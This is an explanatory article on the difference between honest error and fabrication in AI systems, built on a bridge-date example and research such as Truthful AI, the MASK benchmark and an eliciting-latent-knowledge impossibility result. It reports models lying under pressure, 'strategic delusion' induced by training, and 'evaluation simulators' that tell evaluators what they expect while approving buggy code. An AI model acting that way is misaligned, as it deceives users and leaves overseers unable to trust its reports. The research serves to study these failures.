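# Honest Error and Fabrication in AI Truthfulness

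## What honest error and fabrication mean for an AI system

A false statement from an AI system can be an honest error or a fabrication. An honest error is a false claim that the speaker had real grounds for and stated with no more confidence than those grounds allowed. A fabrication is a specific claim that the speaker presents as known or found but has no grounds for. Grounds are whatever supports a claim when it is made: a document, the result of a tool such as a web search, knowledge learned earlier, or an inference from any of these. For example, a historian who copies a wrong date from a misprinted register makes an honest error, while one who invents a date to fill a gap in a footnote fabricates.

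The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. Existing techniques lower the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. Researchers disagree about whether the difference between fabrication and honest error should matter when the speaker is a machine, and about whether anyone can tell the two apart.

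### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes text through layers of connected units to calculate what is likely to come next. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer the developer wants and penalise others. To answer a question, the finished model takes in the supplied text, calculates a likely next word, adds it and repeats. The supplied text may be the question alone, or it may include the user's documents and pages fetched by a search tool. An answer can therefore draw on both the weights and the supplied text, but neither is guaranteed to contain the fact the user wants, and the model produces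 a next word even when both lack it.

The weights can contribute real knowledge, including conclusions the model works out while answering. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers followed the computations inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and then, separately, that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento.

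The same researchers found that the model declines to answer by default, for lack of information, and that a feature for familiar names switches this default off. If a name is familiar but the weights hold nothing else about the person, the default can still switch off, and the model then invents a plausible answer. When the researchers forced the feature on, the model stated that Michael Batkin, a person unknown to it, plays chess. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Still, a reader could not have told from the wording that the answer about Austin had grounds while the answer about chess had none.

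### Five answers about a bridge

Suppose a user asks an AI system when a certain bridge opened, and the true answer is 14 May 1932. The table lists five answers the user might get.

| Answer | Was it true? | Was it believed? | Was the confidence warranted? | Were there grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Repeats "1931" from a supplied archive page that has a misprint | No | Presumably | Yes, if nothing marks the page as unreliable | Yes, the page |
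| **B.** Infers 1931 from the dates of similar bridges, and says so | No | As an estimate | Yes | Yes, an inference |
| **C.** With nothing to go on, states "14 May 1931" | No | Unclear | No | No |
| **D.** With nothing to go on, states "14 May 1932" | Yes, by luck | Unclear | No | No |
| **E.** Has read 1932 and says 1931 | No | Apparently not | No | None for 1931 |

Whether a claim was true depends only on the bridge. D's claim is true and the other four are false, so truth alone is a poor guide to how the system behaved. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods and honest if it asserts only what it believes. In A, the system was honest but not truthful, because it repeated a misprint it had no reason to doubt and gave the user the wrong year.

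A lie differs from a mistake in that the speaker believes the statement is false and wants others to believe it. Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, but the most common one does not require the statement to be false. Someone who thinks a bridge opened in 1931 but says 1932 to mislead has lied, even if 1932 is correct.

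Answer E is a lie, then, if the system believes the page it has read and aims to make the user believe something else. Reading 1932 and answering 1931 is not enough to establish that. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three fairly small models on trivia questions that the models had consistently answered correctly. The new prompts were worded differently, but they were not designed to manipulate the models and gave them no reason to deceive. The models still got some of the questions wrong, sometimes with high certainty. Evans and colleagues avoid the problem of belief by defining AI "lies" as false statements strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth.

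The system expresses confidence through how it words a claim. In B, it labels 1931 as an inference, so the user knows to look further. Had it written only "The bridge opened in 1931", it would have had the same grounds but expressed more confidence than they justified. That answer would be an overclaim rather than an honest error, and it would not be a fabrication because something did support it. A test that records only right or wrong gives both versions of B the same mark. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) identifies this weakness in the dominant way of evaluating hallucination. Researchers use the term "calibration" for the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers.

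Grounds must support a claim at the level of detail the system gives. The dates of similar bridges may support "around 1931" but not "14 May", so a system that added the day to B's estimate would have fabricated the day. Learned knowledge counts as grounds even when the system cannot name its source, much as a person may know the year a war ended without remembering the textbook. Grounds can also mislead, as the archive page does in A. Evans and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to penalise a system for a false statement when all the information pointed to its being true. They would penalise only "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

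### Why fabrication is not a kind of falsehood

Truth and grounds vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | An ordinary correct answer, such as "14 May 1932" copied from an accurate page | **D**, the lucky date |
| **False** | **A**, the misprint; **B**, the labelled inference | **C**, the invented date; **E**, the year that contradicts what the system read |

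Fabrication covers the whole ungrounded column, including D, which is true. In both C and D, the system had no information about the bridge but gave an exact date as if it had looked it up. The only difference is that D's date happens to be correct. If fabrication were defined as a kind of falsehood, D would not count, and a developer who corrected only the false answers would not change the behavior that produced D.

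The philosopher W. K. Clifford made a similar point about people in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagined a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an unsound ship and sends it to sea. Clifford argued that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had been sound and made the voyage safely, because whether he did wrong depends on how he came by his belief. The parallel with D is imperfect, since the shipowner suppressed his doubts and it is far from obvious that a language model does this. But Clifford's conclusion about luck still applies to the model, because a good outcome cannot supply grounds that were missing when it made the claim.

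Entry E meets the definition of fabrication because nothing available to the system supported 1931. It is also a lie if the system had the belief and aim that lying requires. The classification is awkward because it applies even to a pure copying slip, and most people would reserve the word "fabrication" for something less accidental.

### What the word "hallucination" covers

Much of the research on false AI output uses "hallucination" for both honest error and fabrication. The word roughly means plausible output that is false or unsupported. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on automatic summarisation then adopted the word and drew its best-known distinction, between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic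 hallucinations, which add something the source does not support.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied this split to one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Their trained annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were wrong, so a small share were true but unsupported by the article. In one example, an article about the London mayoral election never mentions the year, and a model's summary correctly gives 2016. The model may well have learned the year in training, and learned knowledge counts as grounds for a claim even when the article doesn't support it. The summary may therefore not be a case of answer D, though it looks like one.

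The meaning of "hallucination" shifted again as people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source. Many authors now use the word for any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might call it correct. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines "extrinsic" hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, so a false answer that agrees with that data does not count as a hallucination.

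Researchers also define "fabrication" in different ways. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the word only for output that nobody can verify against real-world knowledge. In *HALoGEN* (2025), Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues use it for cases where the training data contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one.

The definition determines which of the bridge answers count as hallucinations. If a hallucination is any factual error, A, B, C and E qualify and D does not. If it is a claim that contradicts a source or has no source behind it, E is an intrinsic hallucination, C and D are extrinsic ones, and A does not count because it is faithful to the page. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the word to confident errors, which would exclude B and include A. They audited papers from five major conferences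 with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. If a developer announces 40% fewer hallucinations without defining the term, they may have stopped a model from inventing dates, or they may only have given it better archive pages.

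### Why the difference matters in practice

Correcting the archive page or checking it against a second source would fix A. Training the system to say "I don't know" more often would do little for A and might teach the system to disregard good documents. Supplying the missing record would fix B, and the system's behavior needs no correction. For C and D, the developer can supply a source or train the system to admit that it has none. To find cases like D, the developer has to look among answers that a fact-checker would pass. More documents would not fix E, because the system already had the right one.

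Ravichander and colleagues found a comparable mixture when they searched large bodies of training text for the origins of errors that models had made. Of 29 non-existent software packages that Llama-3-70B tried to use, 21 appeared in a web collection that probably resembles its training data. Some of the tested models' wrong package names were used only within one project or belonged to packages since withdrawn, which is close to the misprint in A. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, and the training text offered little basis for the story. Ravichander and colleagues expect retrieval, or fetching documents when a question is asked, to help with obscure facts. Where the collection lacks the fact, they think it may work better for the model to state its uncertainty.

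An experiment with three models supports this for one pair of causes. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated wrong answers to questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier trial from wrong answers to questions it had never got right. They then added an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise". The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors in the first group, depending on the model and the set-up, but never more than 3.2% in the second. The models were small and the questions were short trivia, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap between the groups is wide. The two groups do not correspond to honest error and fabrication, because a model that lacks a fact can estimate openly, as in B, or invent, as in C. Kim and colleagues report the same pattern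 with a different test. They found that existing remedies work far better on errors that some rewording of the question corrects than on errors that survive every rewording. They call the persistent errors "confabulations", a word that other researchers use for wrong answers that change when the question is asked again.

The cases also differ in how much a user should trust the system afterwards. A user who discovers the misprint behind A has reason to doubt other dates from that archive page, but little reason to doubt the system's other answers. A user who learns how C came about has to doubt every exact detail the system gives without a source, including details that have so far proved right, since any of them may be another D. If E was a lie, the user cannot safely rely on even a sourced answer until they have read the source.

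## The view that only the falsehood counts

On the view that only the falsehood counts, evaluators should judge an AI system by what it says, not its state of mind. A guidebook author who copies a wrong date from a chatbot will print the same error whether the chatbot repeated a misprint, invented the date or lied. Evans and colleagues argued for this view in detail in 2021. They wanted standards that regulators or the industry could apply to AI systems in general, including systems whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

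### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Their definitions relate what a system states, what it believes and what is true. In the formulas below, S is any statement and the arrow means "implies".

| Property | Definition, for every S | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | states(S) ⟹ true(S) | It states only what is true |
| Honest | states(S) ⟹ believes(S) | It states only what it believes |
| Undeluded | believes(S) ⟹ true(S) | It believes only what is true |

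A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must also be truthful, because it states only what it believes, and its beliefs are true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, as answer A shows. Truthfulness does not strictly imply honesty either, since a system could state a truth it does not believe. But Evans and colleagues consider a fully truthful system almost certain to be honest, and it is hard to see how a system could answer thousands of questions correctly while believing different answers.

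A system that has no beliefs and produces no statements satisfies all three formulas, so developers also have to aim for useful answers. In practice, "truthful" means that a system rarely produces false statements.

This is what Evans and colleagues call narrow truthfulness. A broadly truthful system would also be clear and well calibrated, and would not use true statements to mislead. They want AI systems to have these qualities but think the broad notion is too vague to serve as a standard. Under the narrow standard, evaluators disregard why the system made a statement and how a particular listener reacted to it, and the system can almost always stay silent.

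They define an AI "lie" as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth, which also leaves out intent. Suppose a sales chatbot falsely tells customers that a hat blocks ultraviolet light. If it would say so whether or not the hat did, but would stop once the claim no longer helped sales, the claim is a lie in this sense, even if the chatbot has no beliefs. People with self-serving biases do a weaker version of the same thing without meaning to deceive anyone. By this definition, answer E is a lie only if saying 1931 somehow benefited the speaker, so a copying slip would not count.

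### What false answers do to listeners

Evans and colleagues argue that the harm of a false statement does not depend on whether the AI system believed it. Readers have only the text to judge by, and experiments show that false text can persuade them.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to try what they described as a new AI health assistant (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Each participant sent one prompt from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants who got the more conversational version found it more credible.

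Liao and Sundar also varied the chance to check the answer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click one if they wished, and the rest saw neither an icon nor a button. Trust fell only among those who clicked. Nearly half of those given the option chose to check, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Because every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether people would have found accurate answers more believable.

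In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. The prompts allowed the models to lie. The experiments showed no consistent advantage for the truth. The models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, and participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. But arguing against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

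When Costello and colleagues told the model to provide only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Its task was still to promote them, so restricting what it could say protected listeners without changing its goal. This is good evidence for judging statements. But the restriction depends on the model being able to recognise inaccurate claims, and a model can still mislead by selecting true facts, which narrow truthfulness allows.

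### From falsehoods to negligent falsehoods

A flat ban on falsehoods would be unworkable, partly because evaluators often don't know what is false. Evans and colleagues therefore start from "suspected falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the context and on how confident the system sounds. Even a claim more than 50% likely to be true may be unacceptable if the system presents it as certain.

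The system making the statement cannot always know what is false either, so they would penalise a suspected falsehood only if it was negligent, meaning that an AI system could feasibly have recognised the risk. To decide that, an evaluator would weigh three things:

- what information the system had access to;
- how well contemporary AI can understand the topic;
- what standards of evidence apply, which may be stricter for legal information than for television recommendations.

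Evans and colleagues expressly exclude the system's reason for making a statement from their test. The test treats a slip, an invention and a calculated deception alike if the words and the available information are the same. It resembles legal negligence, which also depends on what a careful person would have done. Evans and colleagues accept that later standards might consider whether a falsehood was motivated or whether the system was honest, but they think truthfulness is the best place to start.

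### How an evaluator would judge the five answers

Evaluators would first decide whether the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, using everything known, including facts discovered later. They would then decide whether it was negligent, considering only information that the system could easily have found or that its developer or owner should have given it. They could therefore find a statement false without finding anyone at fault.

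Evaluators would also compare the system with other AI systems and disregard its own ability. Otherwise, an unscrupulous company could excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak system, or one that only seemed weak. Suppose the sales chatbot claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. If almost all similar systems would have given a more truthful answer in the same position, even if that answer was "I don't know", the claim was negligent. This comparison works poorly where few similar systems exist or all of them have the same incentive to exaggerate. Evaluators could then build their own system for comparison, but that might be expensive.

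Evans and colleagues also describe a method in which the evaluators score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. A group of benchmark AI systems, trained to predict the evaluators' scores, also scores the statement. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. The table applies this method to the five answers about the bridge, using made-up scores and a threshold of 0.5. It assumes that the evaluators have the correct record and that the benchmark systems have only the information the answering system had.

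| Answer | Evaluators' score | Benchmark score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Repeats the misprint, 1931 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Not negligent |
| **B.** Infers 1931 and says so | 0.80 | 0.70 | Not negligent |
| **C.** Invents "14 May 1931" | 0.00 | 0.01 | Negligent |
| **D.** Invents "14 May 1932", correctly | 1.00 | 0.01 | Not negligent |
| **E.** Has read 1932, says 1931 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Negligent |

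An honest error like A may or may not be negligent, depending partly on whether the archive page deserved trust. Evans and colleagues would not call a false statement negligent if there were good reasons to believe its source. If there were none, they would attribute the failure to the system's developer or to the person or organisation it was acting for. If the system also had a search tool that could have found the right date in seconds, most comparable systems might have checked, and A would then be negligent even though there were good reasons to believe the page.

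B passes because the system labels its inference. Evans and colleagues would treat unsettled questions the same way. They suggest that a system could be negligent if it flatly states that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but not if it gives the same opinion as a tentative reading of disputed evidence. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The danger is that developers will make systems add caveats to everything, but Evans and colleagues expect this to irritate users enough that they prefer systems that don't.

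C and E get the same verdict, although one is an invention and the other may be a lie. Penalties would depend on how far a statement was from the truth, whatever the motive. Getting a bridge's opening date wrong by one year would be a minor violation in either case.

### The case against judging belief

Regulators could instead require AI systems to be honest, that is, never to assert anything they do not believe. Evans and colleagues see value in this but give three reasons it would not be enough by itself.

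One problem with an honesty standard is that outsiders may be unable to find out what a system believes. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might build one that is very hard to interpret, perhaps one to which the word "belief" hardly applies. Training could also produce such a system unintentionally, if the system earned more reward by getting around the honesty check. Regulators could limit certification to systems whose honesty they can verify, but the extra expense and restrictions might deter developers from taking part.

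This argument gets weaker as researchers get better at measuring belief. A truthfulness standard also needs such measurements for some statements. When a system says "I don't know when the bridge opened", it makes a claim about itself that evaluators can check directly only by looking inside the system. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that without reliable tools for doing this, evaluators would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the system's other behavior fits the claim, and that this would often be insufficient. This matters because "I don't know" is what the system should have said in C and D.

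An AI system may also have no single speaker. When a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, people might still say that the company lied. In an AI product, one part might read the correct date on a web page, another might garble it in a summary, and a third might give the garbled date to the user. If no part has said anything it disbelieves, none has violated the honesty rule. Under a truthfulness standard, regulators could still hold the company responsible, as long as the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood. Evaluators could know exactly what each part believed and still find no dishonest speaker, so better measurement would not solve this problem. Anyone who wants to judge belief has to explain what it means for the whole system to believe something.

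The remaining argument is that rewarding honesty can teach a system to believe convenient falsehoods. Suppose training rewards the sales chatbot for every hat it sells and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs. Telling customers the truth about the hats loses sales, and lying incurs the penalty. But if training makes the chatbot believe the hats are better than they are, it can make the sales and avoid the penalty. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". A developer could also cause it deliberately, perhaps switching the false belief on only when the system talks to customers so that it doesn't affect the system's other tasks.

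A truthfulness standard removes this loophole because a false statement is still false when the speaker believes it. Evans and colleagues argue from incentives and report no experiment, so they establish a risk but not how often it would occur. For this to happen, training would have to change the system's beliefs more readily than it taught the system to tell the truth or hide its lies. An evaluator could also expose the delusion by asking what evidence the chatbot had for its belief. The argument is therefore an objection to checking belief alone, but not to examining the grounds for a claim.

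### Objections to the negligence standard

Answer D is the clearest problem. Given what the system knew, "14 May 1932" was almost certain to be wrong, yet the answer passes because the evaluators have a record showing that it was right. Without the record, they too would give the date a very low score and find the answer negligent. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could cancel a penalty when a suspected falsehood later turns out to be true. The final verdict on D could then depend on whether someone finds the record years later, even though the system produced the date the same way in either case.

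Their best reply is that evaluators can assess whole systems as well as single statements, by measuring how often a system states negligent falsehoods across many questions. A system that picks a day at random from a ten-year period will be right about once in 3,650 attempts, so a test with enough questions about dates would expose it. The reply is much weaker for yes-or-no questions, where about half of a system's random guesses would be correct and so pass the test.

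The standard also brings back part of the distinction it was meant to avoid. Asking what information a system had is very close to asking whether it had grounds, which is why evaluators excuse A and penalise C. However, they consider only the information available to the system, not what it used. Suppose two systems receive the misprinted page. One takes 1931 from it, while the other ignores it and makes up a year that happens to be 1931. The evaluators have to give both the same verdict, because the words and the available information are identical. They would discover the difference only when the second system had no page and invented another date. A supporter of the standard could answer that this is also when the habit starts to do harm, but a developer would want to find it earlier.

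Verdicts would also change as AI improves, because Evans and colleagues want evaluators to keep updating the systems they use for comparison. A system could then give the same answer from the same information and pass one year but fail in a later one. This is reasonable if the aim is to make developers keep up with what is possible. It is less helpful for deciding whether the answer was an honest error, because the system had the same grounds for it both times. It also complicates claims of progress, since a developer who reports fewer negligent falsehoods than last year has to use the same benchmark for both years.

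Finally, evaluators need to understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but they expected this to change. When a system surpasses its evaluators, they can penalise claims they can't check, which deprives users of accurate information it could provide, or accept them, which leaves it free to lie. Evans and colleagues suggest using trusted AI systems to evaluate the others, or verifying that developers used a training method that reliably produces truthful systems, though an evaluator who relies on the training method is no longer judging only what the system said.

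## The view that the system's belief is what counts

An evaluator could also call a false statement an honest mistake if the system believed it and dishonest if it did not. Answers A and E give the user the same wrong year, 1931. On this view, A was an honest mistake, but E was dishonest if the system believed the page it had read.

Belief matters for predicting what a system will do next. A model that is wrong because it lacks a fact should improve once it learns the fact, but a model that contradicts its own beliefs may keep doing so however much it learns. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model can seem to become more honest just by learning more.

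### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, define a lie in the usual way, as a statement that the speaker believes is false but intends others to believe. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so they use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to deceive, if that answer is consistent with its replies to related questions.

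The benchmark has 1,500 examples. The researchers published 1,000 and held back 500 to check for overfitting, where a model does well only on examples it has already seen. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, in which a false statement would serve some purpose. For instance, the model might have to write a press statement for an official who wants poverty to look lower. The rate it gives is its statement, S.
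2. In neutral prompts, they ask the model for the same fact three times. Its answer is its belief, B.
3. They check that the three answers agree. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict, or the model does not know, they record that it has no belief.
4. A second language model converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. Comparing S with B measures honesty, and comparing B with the truth measures accuracy.

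The table applies this to the poverty rate, using made-up answers.

| Statement under pressure | Answers to the neutral question | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% each time | Honest | Accurate |
| 9% | 11.4% each time | Lie | Accurate |
| 9% | 9% each time | Honest | Inaccurate |
| 9% | 9%, then 13%, then 10% | No belief, so no lie | No belief |

The model in the third row makes an honest mistake, since it gives the wrong rate both with and without pressure. An evaluator who looked only at the press statement could not tell this mistake from the lie in the second row.

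Ren and colleagues tried to exclude other explanations for a changed answer. They avoided prompts that claimed new evidence, which might alter the model's belief, and obviously fictional prompts, which would deceive nobody. They counted noncommittal replies to the pressure prompt, such as "some people say", as evasive. In place of a separate test for intent, they wrote scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone.

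Two checks support the scoring. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases. They also took OpenAI's GPT-4o out of its assigned role after it had answered and asked whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark marked as clearly honest or clearly a lie.

### What the models did under pressure

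Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models, and none openly stated its belief in even half of the examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, answering honestly in 47.6% of the examples and lying in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% and xAI's Grok 2 in 63.0%, although both answered more than 70% of the neutral questions accurately. The older Llama 2 70B was accurate only 40.6% of the time, against 82.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but lied about as often, at 26.7%. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this similarity.

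The same prompt did not always produce the same result. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied at least once, the lying rate rose to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63.0% for GPT-4o.

Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly) and −0.60 with the honesty score. The second correlation is negative partly because smaller models have fewer stable beliefs and so fewer opportunities to lie. When Ren and colleagues removed the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative, and with ten runs per prompt it disappeared. The results are therefore only weak evidence that scale made the models less honest.

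The rates are also much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, the prompt writers targeted a list of 2024 models, looking for situations in which those models would contradict themselves. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and a prompt that worked on a 2024 model may not work on a current one. The method of separating honesty from accuracy still applies to newer models.

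Some of the lies may be closer to obedience. Scale Labs reports that 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories, and around half of those about disinformation, openly ask for a statement that contradicts the model's belief. A model that writes a false press release on request is not obviously lying to the person who requested it, although it may help that person deceive the public. Ren and colleagues count both lying to the requester and helping the requester deceive others as lies. They also found that adding an instruction to be "honest and truthful" raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. The instruction contained no facts, so it raised the scores by changing what the models stated rather than what they knew.

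### Inventions that the benchmark does not count

Suppose a model is given a pressure prompt to write a visitor leaflet with the bridge's opening date, and it writes "14 May 1931". When asked neutrally, it gives a different date each time. Ren and colleagues would record that it has no belief about the date, so the date in the leaflet would not count as a lie. Answers C and D would both be classified the same way if the system's answers vary like this.

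This fits their definition, because a speaker with no belief has nothing to contradict. But it distorts the honesty score, which is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, lied in 13.1% of the examples, so its honesty score of 86.9% was the highest in the full results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%. Yet Llama was openly honest in only 13.9% of the examples. In the other 73%, it evaded the question, refused or had no stable belief. Any figure it invented without a belief improved its score as much as an honest answer would have.

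One of the benchmark's six prompt categories, "fabricated statistics", tests whether a model will invent or manipulate numbers. Even there, an answer counts as a lie only if the model knows the right number and gives a different one. If the model doesn't know the number and makes one up, the answer is plainly a fabrication but isn't scored as a lie.

The benchmark could also count an invention as a belief. Because an opening date isn't a yes-or-no question, the model would get the neutral question three times and no indirect questions. If it answered "14 May 1931" every time, it would pass the consistency check, and C would count as an honest mistake. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which they take as evidence that these models have more coherent knowledge. That is the most likely explanation for well-documented facts, which make up much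 of the benchmark, but repetition alone cannot show where an answer came from.

### The referee and the linesmen

MASK finds honest mistakes by comparing answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains how such mistakes arise and when a developer can expect them to disappear. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that the people questioning it cannot observe.

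Friedl and colleagues describe the system's situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables joined by arrows. Circles stand for facts about the world, a square for the system's decision and a diamond for its reward. An arrow from one circle to another means the first fact influences the second. Arrows into the square show what the system can observe before it answers. Probabilities attached to the diagram describe how strong each influence is. They use two such diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the system represents it.

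An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value in the first diagram. It is honest if it is the system's best guess according to the second. In symbols, when the system has observed *o*, the answer *y* is honest if

P(*y* | *o*) ≥ P(*y′* | *o*) for every other possible answer *y′*,

where P is probability according to the system's own diagram.

In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen, the assistants who watch from the edge of the pitch, to decide whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. On a rare occasion when they are wrong, the referee repeats their call. He has an accurate picture of the world and uses it properly, but his information is bad, so he is honest without being truthful. Answer A is the same kind of mistake, with the archive page in place of the linesmen.

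A second referee wrongly believes that his linesmen, who are always right, have taken bribes. When they report that a goal is onside, he ignores them and rules it offside. He too is honest, because he says what he thinks most likely. This time the error comes from his model of the world rather than from the information he was given.

The case of the suspicious referee makes answer E harder to classify. A system that reads 1932 and says 1931 may have ignored the page because it wrongly judged the page unreliable. On the belief view, E would then be an honest mistake. We can't tell whether this happened from the text of the answer or from the fact that the system read the right date.

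### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither source of error is present. The system must be in a position to guess correctly, meaning that its observations always single out one most likely value, which is almost certainly the true one. They show that this is equivalent to the observations giving the true value a probability of 1. This requirement is strict enough to exclude linesmen who are right 99% of the time.

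The system must also be capable enough. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that a system that performs nearly perfectly across many changes in its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of it. If the system's performance is only slightly below perfect, the error in its probabilities is also small. When that error is below one half, the system's model gives the true answer a probability above one half and every alternative a probability below one half. The system's best guess is therefore always correct, and a policy of giving honest answers is the same as a policy of giving true ones.

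The result assumes that the system and the real world share the same set of variables, which excludes cases where an AI system divides up the world differently from its developers. It also assumes that the system does not misread what it observes, that its best policy changes when the facts do, and that its answers do not alter the facts on which its reward depends. The last assumption is easier to accept when a system answers a question about a bridge than when an AI agent acts on its own answers.

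A developer who rewards true answers therefore also rewards honest ones. If an infallible video review checks every call and the first referee earns a reward for each correct one, his best policy is to make the call he thinks is most likely right. He will sometimes be wrong, but he can't expect to gain by contradicting his belief. This argument assumes the belief is fixed, so it does not address strategic delusion, in which training changes the belief.

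### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

Real evaluators make mistakes, and this changes what the system learns. Suppose the people marking its answers rely on the misprinted archive page. A system that has worked out from other records that the bridge opened in 1932 will earn more reward by answering 1931. Friedl and colleagues call a system that gives the answers its evaluator would think correct an "evaluation simulator". They prove that if the system can learn to predict the mistakes evaluators make during training, every system that maximises the reward in all circumstances will be an evaluation simulator, and so dishonest.

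Their impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluators make no mistakes during training. In their example, two systems learn to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. All the labels are right, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs in harder code. One system learns to say whether the code is correct, and the other learns to predict what the engineer would say. Both get full marks in training because their answers are the same there. Given harder code with a bug the engineer would miss, the first reports the bug and the second says the code is fine.

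According to the theorem, a training method that would accept any system with top marks may produce the second system. This can happen if the evaluators would be wrong in even one situation outside training, as is probably true of all human evaluators.

The paper's title suggests a stronger result than the one Friedl and colleagues prove, which is that such training cannot guarantee an honest system. The training might still produce one, and they do not estimate how often it would fail. The theorem also does not apply to methods that can favor honest systems over others with equal marks. They suggest getting feedback from tools that examine a model's internal state, which would require probes or similar tools to detect beliefs reliably.

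If a system's belief is what counts, the theorem means that a perfect record on questions people can check doesn't prove that the system's errors on other questions are honest. The second system may know about the bug when it approves the faulty code, while a less capable but honest system might approve the same code because it missed the bug.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its "truthful" rule is that "Claude only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", which Evans and colleagues would call honesty. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. False statements in a persuasive essay or a role that the user has requested do not break the rule, because they are "performative".

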